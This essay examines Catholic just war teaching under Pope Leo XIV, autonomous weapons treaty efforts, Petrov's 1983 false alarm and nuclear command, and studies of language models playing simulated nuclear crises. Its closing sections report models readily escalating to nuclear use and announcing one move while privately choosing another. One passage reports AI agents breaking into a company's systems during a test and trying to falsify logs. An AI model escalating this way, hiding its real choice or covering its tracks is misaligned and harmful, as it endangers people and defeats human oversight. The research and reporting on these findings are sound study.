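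The view that Leo narrows just war theory best explains the whole encyclical. He keeps defence, last resort, proportionality and the protection of civilians, but drops the idea that a war can be good enough to be called "just". Paragraph 2309 of the Catechism was already close to this position, since it sets conditions for "legitimate defense by military force" and mentions just war doctrine only as the traditional name for them.

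### McElroy's change of emphasis, and the review

In March, Cardinal McElroy judged the Iran war by six just war conditions. In April, according to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal McElroy sees 3 ‘major distortions of Catholic teaching’* (2026), he still defended those conditions as "an objective set of stringent criteria" against people who treated them as a rule of thumb. By the end of June, he had told Catholic News Service that "basically no war is just" and that the phrase "just war" is a misuse of terms, though military force is sometimes legitimate. In September, in *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*, he welcomed "tremendous progress" towards putting peacebuilding and active nonviolence at the centre of Catholic thought.

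His wording has changed more than his priorities, since in 2024 he already called just war theories a secondary element of Catholic teaching, behind the duty not to wage war at all. But if force is only sometimes legitimate, the Church has to state when, and the conditions he used in March are the obvious candidates. His verdict on Iran was persuasive partly because readers could check it against a published list of conditions.

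Catholic Culture's *Cardinal McElroy sees peacebuilding as eclipsing just war tradition* also quotes McElroy's complaint about the end of paragraph 2309 of the Catechism, which leaves the evaluation of the conditions to those responsible for the common good. He called that statement "unfortunate" and said it helped speed up the theory's conversion into an excuse for war. Governments have used it that way, but the sentence does not make them the only judges. It also usefully places the decision to go to war with human officeholders, which McElroy does not mention. Leo's paragraph 200 requires human control over lethal force but does not name anyone who must judge the war itself. A revised Catechism could keep the officials' duty to judge for themselves and add that bishops and citizens may contest the result.

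Reports of a revision vary in strength. The Week describes the Church as already reviewing the doctrine, and quotes Luis Parrales of *The Atlantic*, who sees the task as creating a "successor theory". Letters from Leo's *No War Is Blessed by God* attributes a plan for a formal revision to unnamed Vatican officials. The firmer evidence is Leo's request in June for further theological work and McElroy's expectation that it will refine the teaching. Cardinal Tarcisio Isao Kikuchi of Tokyo said that several cardinals at the June meeting proposed a joint statement supporting the pope on war. They dropped the idea because some cardinals were absent, and encouraged bishops' conferences to express support in their own countries. Leo's request for study does not amend the Catechism, so its four conditions still bind Catholics.

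### The case for keeping the theory

The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory* (2026) compares bad just war arguments to counterfeit money, which is no reason to abolish currency. The comparison is apt, but a central bank can examine a suspect note and withdraw it, whereas a government that misuses just war theory usually judges its own case. Governments can misuse self-defence too. Russia invoked the right of self-defence when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Trump said he was defending Americans when he attacked Iran. If misuse were enough to make a moral idea obsolete, Leo would have to reject self-defence as well.

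Word on Fire's *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory* (2026), from an American Catholic media organisation, makes the fullest critique. It describes as ironic that Leo, a member of the Augustinian order, trusts so much in dialogue when Augustine had a much darker view of human nature. It also criticises both Leo and Francis for not engaging with the long scholarly debate about the theory. It identifies only two possible replacements for the theory as a guide to war, utilitarianism, which it describes as doing whatever achieves one's goals most efficiently, and realism, which leaves ethics out. It omits a strict ethic of defence, like the rules that let a police officer shoot an attacker, even though this is close to what Leo proposes.

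The article's best evidence is a remark Leo made to journalists on 6 June, three weeks after the date of his encyclical. In the *New York Times* translation, which Word on Fire quotes, he said that in Iran "the criteria for a just war are not present". Giangrave's translation, "There is no just war there", is less specific. If the *Times* translation is more accurate, Leo was still using the criteria to condemn a war.

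Word on Fire is less convincing when it accuses the encyclical of implying that all sides in a war are morally equal, because Leo writes in paragraph 216 that remaining neutral is unjust in some conflicts. The charge applies better to his Palm Sunday remark that Jesus rejects the prayers of "those who wage war", since that phrase also covers people fighting in defense.

Robert Maginnis, a retired US Army infantry officer, replies from a Protestant perspective in The Washington Stand. He argues that just war doctrine is what distinguishes Ukraine's defence from Russia's invasion, and that aggression, not the doctrine, is the obstacle to peace. Leo can accept that distinction, because it already follows from the right to self-defence. But Ukraine also has to decide whether to bomb refineries deep inside Russia and how long to fight for Crimea, and the right to self-defence alone is little help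 with either decision. Maginnis agrees with Leo that nobody should entrust decisions about life and death to machines.

In *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (2026), Craig Albert, who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University, describes a conflict between his Catholic faith and his profession. He does not think just war theory is outdated, and he wants democracies to keep developing military AI with much stronger guardrails, because they may need it to protect the human dignity that Leo defends. He is closer to the encyclical than he suggests, since Leo asks for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on military AI and does not demand that armies give it up. They disagree about autonomous weapons if Albert would let guardrails replace a person's decision to kill.

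Anthony Pfaff, who heads strategic research at the US Army War College, and Patrick Granfield, a former Pentagon speechwriter, wrote about the encyclical in *Foreign Policy*. The Bulgarian news site Actualno summarises their article in *Папа Лъв XIV срещу войната на машините*. They begin with a priest who blessed a Ukrainian attack drone near Zaporizhzhia during Holy Week, and note that the drone had a human operator but the next generation may not. They accept part of Leo's criticism. But if the Church gave up just war theory, they doubt that states would become pacifist and expect that the world would lose a shared standard that has helped to limit violence for centuries. They also find related limits in Chinese thought, such as Mozi's condemnation of offensive war, that could help rival powers agree on rules.

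Pfaff and Granfield also argue against replacing just war theory with a principle of proportionate defence, because that principle would tell a government when it may fight but give too little guidance to planners, targeting staff and soldiers. They want commanders, ethicists, lawyers and engineers to revise the theory together and to build protections for civilians into systems before armies use them.

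Their model for the revision is proxy war, in which a state that arms a militia shares the guilt for any abuses it ignores. With both militias and autonomous weapons, the distance between the decision and the killing makes it harder to assign blame. An army has less excuse with software, though, because it can measure a program's error rate before using it, while a militia can hide its intentions from its sponsor.

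### Moral judgement and calculation

Leo rejects talk of "artificial moral agents", machines that might tell right from wrong more consistently than people do. He writes that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person. USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026) accordingly calls moral judgement in war an exclusively human domain.

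Proportionality has always required estimates. A commander who does not ask how many people live in a building has not judged whether striking it is proportionate, and Francis's own case against war compares its risks with its benefits. Leo's wording leaves calculation a place in the judgement, since he denies that it is enough on its own.

Suppose a commander can attack a radar in two ways. The first will kill four bystanders. The second has a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 10 per cent chance of killing 40. The expected number of deaths is four either way, so somebody has to decide how much the worst case matters. A programmer could write a rule that rejects any option that might kill more than 20 people, but he would be making that moral judgement when he wrote the rule, perhaps years before the attack and without knowing anything about the street where it would happen.

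The principle also applies to people. If officers in Gaza treated a limit of 15 civilian deaths as permission to kill that many, they themselves reduced judgement to a number.

A harder objection is that an autonomous system might kill fewer civilians by mistake than officers do. Suppose officers wrongly kill 30 civilians in every 1,000 strikes and the system kills 10. Keeping officers in charge would then kill 20 more civilians per 1,000 strikes. The rule against intending the death of innocents does not settle which to use, because all these deaths are mistakes. But an army could also have officers judge each strike with the system's warnings in front of them. This may lead to fewer wrongful deaths than using either alone, and the army can test whether it does.

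If the tests showed that officers mostly made things worse when they overruled the system, more people would die under Leo's rule. Its defenders would have to argue that an army wrongs a man by killing him when no person has considered his case, and that this wrong is serious enough to justify accepting more deaths. Leo's phrase about recognising the other as a person suggests that argument, but he does not say how many more deaths would be acceptable to avoid the wrong.

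### The Holy See at the UN weapons talks

Leo's call for an international framework became a formal proposal in November. Payne reports in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* that the Holy See, the pope's government, addressed a position paper dated 19 November 2026 to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty from the early 1980s that restricts landmines and other weapons. The Holy See wants a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and a moratorium on developing them until one exists.

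The paper repeats the encyclical's demand for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". This standard excludes nominal oversight. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target lacks effective control, and one who does not know how often the system is wrong is hardly aware of what he is doing. To enforce the standard, a treaty would have to set conditions that inspectors can check, such as a minimum time for each review.

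The Holy See also argues that making peace after a war depends partly on how the armies fought it. This recalls Augustine's advice to Boniface to fight for the sake of peace. People may well find it harder to forgive an enemy who sent machines to hunt them, though armies have caused lasting hatred with every kind of weapon.

*The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an International Committee of the Red Cross blog article, also cites the encyclical but proposes a more selective treaty. It would ban autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. The writer fears that automated force will most harm the countries least able to build or resist it. His proposal would let a ship keep its automatic missile defences, which a moratorium on all autonomous weapons might ban.

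Ukraine is the hardest case for a moratorium. *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees with Leo that just war theory is outdated, but regards Ukraine's use of AI with autonomous weapons as legitimate defence against aggression. If Ukraine stopped developing such weapons and Russia did not, the moratorium would help the aggressor. Inspectors would also struggle to detect cheating, because a software update can turn a drone that needs an operator into one that does not.

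In 1995 the convention's members banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But the members work by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. When they failed to agree on a total ban on anti-personnel landmines, governments that wanted one negotiated it outside the convention in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, but probably without some of the countries building the most advanced of these weapons.

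## The false missile warning of 1983 and human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have been unable to agree on a treaty about autonomous weapons, but they have been more willing to promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. People who want that promise often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who rejected a computer's report of an American missile attack in 1983. The evidence suggests that Soviet launch procedures protected the world at least as much as Petrov's judgement did, although popular accounts credit him alone with preventing a nuclear war.

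### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. It was a tense month. On 1 September, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people on board (WGBH, *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77*, 2017). Ground radars could give Soviet leaders about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. The satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

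A siren sounded and the word "launch" lit up on a red screen. The computer reported one American missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong.

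Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He had several reasons for doubt:

- His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and he did not think anyone would start a war with five.
- He had no visual confirmation. Podvig writes that the satellite picture did not show a launch, while Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, blames poor weather for preventing the check.
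- The ground radars had reported nothing. This was weak evidence in the first minutes, because they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon.
- The satellite system had entered service only in December 1982 and had a record of false alarms. Petrov, an engineer, had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. Chatham House adds that the high reliability rating itself made him suspicious, because the system should not have been able to give it in those conditions.

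He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He reported a false alarm.

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. One satellite, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up, and in line with both the sun and a missile field in Montana. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most reflected light and a missile's hot exhaust would stand out. But near the autumn equinox, high clouds could reflect a bright flash of sunlight straight into the sensor. Forden and colleagues call this a guess, though the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite the next year to watch the same fields from a different angle. Russia Matters reports that programmers also rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

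If this explanation is right, the crew found no fault because nothing had broken. The sensor had detected a real flash, and the program had misclassified it as a missile launch.

### What Petrov did and did not decide

Petrov could neither order a launch nor prevent one. His report went to the headquarters of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces, and then to the General Staff. Podvig describes what had to happen after that:

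1. The General Staff validated the alarm and set up a conference call that probably included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
2. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command". In peacetime Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command only made it possible to send one.
3. The General Staff waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
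4. The leaders then decided whether to fire, and they could decide not to.

Podvig finds no evidence that the higher command centres were ready to treat the alarm as real. Even if they had been, he thinks they would at most have sent the preliminary command. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he says in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025).

Chatham House is more alarmed, writing that the false warning could very easily have led to nuclear war. But it accepts that the Soviet Union probably did not plan to launch on a warning alone, which weakens that claim. Almost no documents are available, so Podvig relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and frightened leaders do not always follow procedure.

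Other Soviet false alarms support him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing the system to a senior party official. Without telling his superiors, he ran training data that showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached the General Staff, and a headquarters cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s about 30 command centres of the missile forces received an order to go on combat alert because of a technical fault, and only one obeyed.

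The United States had similar scares. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct one of them. A faulty computer chip made displays show large numbers of incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers then found that the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

Petrov's report still mattered, because it gave his superiors an early and correct reason to discount the alarm. He also needed courage to contradict a system that the Soviet military was proud of. Investigators later examined his conduct, and he believed they wanted to blame him for the system's defects.

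If Petrov really thought the odds were even, he expressed more certainty to his superiors than he had. It would have been more accurate to say that he doubted the alarm and could not confirm it. But confirming a false alarm would have been a much more dangerous mistake than dismissing a real attack, because it would have pushed nervous leaders a step closer to war. Radars would have detected a real attack within minutes, and Soviet forces could still have retaliated after the first explosions.

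### Launching before the warheads land

A government that launches on warning fires its nuclear missiles in response to sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead lands. Soviet planners considered this policy in the late 1960s and rejected it. The United States keeps it as an option, largely because an enemy could destroy land-based missiles in their silos. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to "reliable data" on a missile launch, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects the text is partly meant to keep attackers uncertain and that Russian practice has changed less than the wording.

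A real missile attack would easily provide a just cause, since the aggressor has already fired, but it is hard to know that an attack is real. Attacks are so rare that, as with the forecasts a government might have used against Iran, most alarms could be false even with good sensors. A second type of sensor helps a great deal, because sunlight on clouds does not affect radar. But the American fault of 1980 was in equipment that relayed the data, and such a fault can corrupt what a leader sees however many sensors there are.

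Leaders and officers also have little time to act. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. In that time, officers have to detect and assess the attack, reach the president, and leave enough time to send the order. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond, and asked how anyone could apply reason at a time like that. Chatham House estimates that Soviet officers had eight to 15 minutes to check the warning in 1983, and says a launch-on-warning policy might have left them no time to check.

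A retaliatory strike cannot stop warheads already in flight, but it might destroy missiles the enemy has held back for a second attack, or stop an army invading an ally. These aims are legitimate and are the best argument for firing quickly, since the enemy may soon launch the missiles it held back. But striking empty silos protects nobody. If the purpose is to make the enemy suffer in return, the strike is retribution, which the American bishops no longer accept as a reason to fight.

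Necessity requires a leader to compare an immediate launch with a launch after the first explosions. Suppose that launching at once would save *L* lives if the alarm is real, compared with waiting, and would cause *K* deaths if it is false. On numbers alone, launching is better only if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*). If a mistaken launch would start a war that kills 100 million people, the results are:

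| Lives saved by not waiting, if the attack is real | Probability needed to justify launching |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 99.0% |
| 10 million | 90.9% |

*L* has to include the foreign civilians whom the strike would kill. When they are included, launching early may save no lives overall, and then no probability is high enough to justify it. The United States also keeps missile submarines at sea that would survive an attack on its silos, so it can wait and still respond.

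Discrimination and proportionality apply whenever the missiles are fired. A strike on a submarine far out at sea might satisfy both, but many important targets are in or near cities. American officials told the US bishops in the early 1980s that their plans included 60 military targets in Moscow alone. A commander who aimed only at those targets could still destroy the city.

### From condemning use to condemning possession

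Catholic teaching on nuclear weapons is firmest about their use. In *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), paragraph 80, the Second Vatican Council condemned any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities or wide areas with their inhabitants, calling it "a crime against God and man himself". This condemnation covers firing nuclear weapons at populations, but not every possible nuclear strike. On deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, the council said in the next paragraph that an arms race is not a safe way to keep the peace, but it did not condemn possessing the weapons.

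The American bishops went further in *The Challenge of Peace*, which they adopted four months before Petrov's alarm. They rejected attacks on enemy cities, even in retaliation for the destruction of one's own. They could not imagine a case that would justify using nuclear weapons first, and they doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited.

The bishops nevertheless gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance", following a 1982 message in which Pope John Paul II had called it acceptable for the time being. Deterrence had to serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, which excluded plans to fight and win a long nuclear war. Governments should keep an arsenal sufficient for that purpose and not seek superiority, and they had to treat deterrence as a step towards disarmament. The bishops also asked for stronger command and control to prevent accidental use.

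If a country may hardly ever use nuclear weapons, it is not clear how it may threaten to use them. Paul Ramsey had worked on this question in the 1960s. He rejected any threat to kill civilians, and compared it to tying babies to the front bumpers of cars to make people drive carefully, which would be wrong even if it prevented every accident on a holiday weekend.

Ramsey thought a just deterrent could target only military forces. An enemy would fear losing those forces and the unintended civilian deaths that strikes on them would cause. It could also never be sure its cities were safe, since a missile that can hit an air base can hit a town. Ramsey suggested for a time that a government might bluff about attacking cities, but later dropped the idea. Even a bluff would need crews ready to obey an order to attack cities.

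The philosopher Michael Walzer objected that Ramsey relied on the civilian deaths to make the threat work, so he could hardly treat them as a side effect. Ramsey has a partial answer, because in the strike itself the commander would lose nothing if every civilian survived. But a government that depends on those deaths to frighten its enemy has little reason to reduce them, for example by switching to smaller warheads.

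Pope Francis ended the conditional acceptance of nuclear deterrence, at least in his own statements. In November 2017 he said that people should firmly condemn the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession", and at Hiroshima in 2019 he called possession immoral. In paragraph 194 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV criticises the "erroneous belief that nuclear deterrence is an indispensable prerequisite for security".

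Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, sees no difference between Francis and Leo. She argues that encyclicals and council documents outrank the American letter of 1983, which she considers outdated. But Leo denies only that deterrence is indispensable, and someone could agree with him and still think it permissible for now. Francis's clearest condemnations also rank low on Love's scale, because he made them in speeches. Papal teaching is clearly moving against nuclear deterrence, though neither pope has said whether a government must disarm while its rivals do not.

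Other Christians defend deterrence today. Love notes that the Russian Orthodox Church blesses nuclear weapons, and in 2023 its leader, Patriarch Kirill, said they were created by divine providence and had kept Russia free. That argument sets no limits on how a government may use the weapons. Rebeccah Heinrichs, an American defence analyst who writes for the Christian magazine *Providence*, makes a more careful case in *Duty to Deter* (2024). She argues that a government has a duty to protect its people from nuclear attack, and that just war principles favour threatening an enemy's forces and leaders over threatening its population.

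Her side can point out that nuclear-armed powers have not fought a war on the scale of the Second World War since 1945. Other causes may explain that, and eight decades is a short time in which to test a policy whose failure could kill hundreds of millions. But abolition has risks too, since a government that secretly kept ten warheads could dominate those that had given up theirs. Neither Ramsey's argument nor the duty to deter requires launching on warning, because a country can deter an attack with forces that would survive it.

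### Where AI could enter

In 1983 a computer already did the first check on whether a flash was a missile. Machine learning could improve that check. Forden and colleagues noted in 2000 that Russia had collected more than 15 years of data on natural events that resemble launches, which is good material for training a program to reject such events. But nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to use test launches and simulations. Chatham House warns that programmers cannot anticipate every situation.

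In planning, software could match weapons to targets, estimate deaths and fallout, and draft options for a president. This could help him find a less harmful option, or show him that none is proportionate. But if the software drops an option before the briefing, he won't see it and can't choose it.

AI could keep messages moving when an attack damages communications and detect intruders in the network, but an AI system could also break into the network itself. Two members of a US-China expert dialogue proposed safeguards against this in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. They fear that if an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, the victim may have only minutes to decide whether the other government has attacked. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, notes that the system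 might have malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into an outside company's systems during a test and tried to falsify the logs, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports. A government whose missile network had suffered such a break-in would find it hard to believe that nobody had ordered it.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). The agreement covers the final decision but not warning, planning or communications. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers it important, but sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems.

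Stated American policy goes further. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear weapons. "Informing" should cover the work of the officer who assesses an alarm. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. But American law does not require anyone else to agree with the president's decision.

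Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2022. Russia's doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president, but Russia had made no similar commitment about AI by the time China did. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders if its leaders were dead. Podvig writes that designers discussed letting it fire automatically, but that the idea lacked support among the leaders and the system never worked that way. By contrast, a 2022 North Korean law calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an enemy endangers the country's command system. This may mean that officers are given orders in advance, in which case people would still have to carry them out.

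Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start talks between their governments on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Their September summit in Washington produced a plan for a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks classes these as confidence-building measures because they are voluntary and nobody can verify or enforce them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel can work, each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree which of these to share.

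The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", a weaker rule because it leaves out minor ones. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says that Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

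VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement contains the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. However, the leaders and Vladimir Putin did reaffirm in writing that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had said the same in 1985.

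Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, the other expert behind the September proposals, wants both countries to adopt the same definition of "meaningful human control". Otherwise each could use the phrase to describe a different degree of automation. For example, one government might mean that a general questions the evidence, while the other might mean only that a general presses a button when a light turns red.

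### Six minutes and one screen

A president who orders a launch has the legitimate authority to do so, and his order satisfies the 2024 statement. Under the just war tradition, he must also judge that the attack is real and that the response is necessary and proportionate.

Petrov could judge the computer's alarm because he already knew how the system could fail, what a real attack ought to look like, and that other sensors might soon contradict the alarm. A president would probably see a software summary of the data from every sensor, with a confidence figure. He could not debug the program, and his advisers would be looking at the same summary. Under pressure, automation bias would make him even less likely to disagree, so he would be consenting to the software's assessment more than judging it.

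Six minutes may still be enough for a leader to decide to wait. He needs moral certainty that the attack is real before he launches, and he can hardly get it from a single processed report. A reasonable doubt is enough reason to wait, and he may find one by asking whether the radars agree, whether anything else suggests that the enemy wants war, and whether the system has made this kind of mistake before.

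A president can decide years in advance how to answer a real attack and which targets he will never strike, but he cannot judge in advance whether a particular alarm will be real. A supporter of launch on warning could argue that this planning gives the president time to deliberate, as it does for the commanders who set the rules for a ship's automatic defences. But a mistaken nuclear launch would do far more harm than a ship's mistaken shot.

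Each British prime minister decides in advance what submarine commanders should do if an attack has destroyed the government, and writes the instructions in a letter. But a commander opens the letter only after establishing that this has happened, and his submarine is hidden well enough to give him time to find out.

The same approach would suit a president who wants his decision to be a real judgement. He could rule out launching before a confirmed nuclear explosion, and spend money on submarines and backup command posts so that waiting does not leave the country defenceless. An enemy might be more tempted to attack the silos, but it would gain little if the submarines could still retaliate. Countries that keep most of their missiles on land have a harder choice, though the Soviet military thought even they could wait. According to Podvig, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers were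 assumed to survive an attack in one Soviet document, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

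## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In a nuclear crisis, a president's staff could ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarise the sensor data and recommend a response. Researchers have tested such models in simulated crises, in the role of national leaders or their advisers. The models rarely choose all-out nuclear war, but many readily threaten nuclear strikes. Small changes to their instructions can make some of them far more or less willing to launch.

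### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues created eight fictional countries and had a language model act for each one. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, and some games began with an invasion or a cyber attack. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones, and the most violent choices were rare.

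In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and had language models simulate the same teams. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed on the others, where the models could be more aggressive.

A model's aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked it to write out a team's discussion or just state the team's decision. In the written discussions, the imaginary players hardly responded to one another. The simulations also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences, which matters because a real cabinet depends on its members disagreeing.

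### Kenneth Payne's 21 games

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, simulated a longer crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The countries, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the Cold War superpowers around 1960. Alpha has better technology and more warheads, while Beta has a much larger army.

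On every turn, each model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an action and privately chose one, which could be different.

Both sides' choices took effect at the same time. Each side had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the more escalatory option generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Any choice at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps.

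Payne reports tactical nuclear use in all but one of the games (95 per cent). The table shows how often each model crossed each of three thresholds. A game in which a model played itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

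The column for nuclear use counts every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are only threats, so a weapon may have exploded in slightly fewer games than the column shows. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure for threats. The paper also gives 95 per cent for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

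All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it deliberately on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned of an imminent attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, because accidents escalated its already extreme choices. According to some of the paper's footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself, but the main text repeatedly attributes both cases to accidents.

No model chose any of the eight options for withdrawing or making a concession. President Kennedy, by contrast, helped to end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. The models' behaviour is partly a result of the rules. The side that escalated less lost territory, and there was no score for a negotiated peace, so a player who behaved like Kennedy would probably have lost.

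### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2's behavior and results changed the most between the two formats. Without a deadline, it crossed the nuclear threshold in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight appearances and won six of them. Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one.

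Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which people rated its answers, and that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome that restraint. He acknowledges that outsiders cannot prove this. The games with deadlines also used different stories from those without, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

Those stories encouraged nuclear use in other ways. One told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Another said that when the alternative was national destruction, "all options must be considered". A researcher would have to run the same story with and without the deadline to isolate its effect.

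### A nuclear strike on turn 19

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 apparently played Alpha against Gemini. The instructions warned that the enemy was trying to overthrow the player's government, and the game was due to end on turn 20. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 was behind on territory and ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. It wrote that the strikes were "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater" and would avoid population centres. An accident then escalated the order to all-out nuclear war.

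According to the explanation, anything weaker would leave Alpha open to coercion and a coup, which is close to a claim of last resort. But Alpha could have proposed a ceasefire, an option no player chose at any point in the tournament. GPT-5.2 announced the strikes, but an opponent saw announcements only on the following turn, so Gemini could not have given way in time. On the turn before, GPT-5.2 had announced a nuclear threat and then launched only a conventional assault, which was a reason to treat its next threat as another bluff. So Alpha had not shown that other means would fail.

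Right intention is harder to judge. The explanation states an aim that can be good, stopping an enemy's advance. But it also says that Alpha was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)", and the rules made Alpha the aggressor in every game. Payne had each model write its assessment before it chose, and he cites some evidence that the assessments influenced the choices. This does not show that a model has intentions in the sense Aquinas meant. Investigators can question a president about his stated reasons and compare them with his letters and earlier conduct, whereas for a model they have the text and its pattern of choices.

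Proportionality is the test that the strikes fail most clearly. The passages that Payne quotes list enemy forces and supply points as targets but do not estimate how many people would die. Alpha also risked an all-out war. If accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely, the order had a 1.7 to 5 per cent chance of leading to one, far above the 0.1 per cent that reversed the verdict in the earlier escalation example. If such a war would kill 50 million people, even the lower figure means more than 800,000 expected deaths. Alpha would have needed to prevent an enormous evil to justify that risk, but the explanation mentions lost territory and the possible fall of a government.

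### Models that state the tests but do not meet them

GPT-5.2's explanation appears to apply the principle of discrimination, because it limits the strikes to military targets. Payne regards this concern as a persistent feature of the model's reasoning and notes that, unlike Gemini, the model never explicitly threatened civilians. Yet the option it chose on turn 19 included a threat of strategic attack, and in another game it chose an option described as targeting major cities and demanding surrender. Ramsey would have rejected that threat, no matter how carefully the model described its other strikes.

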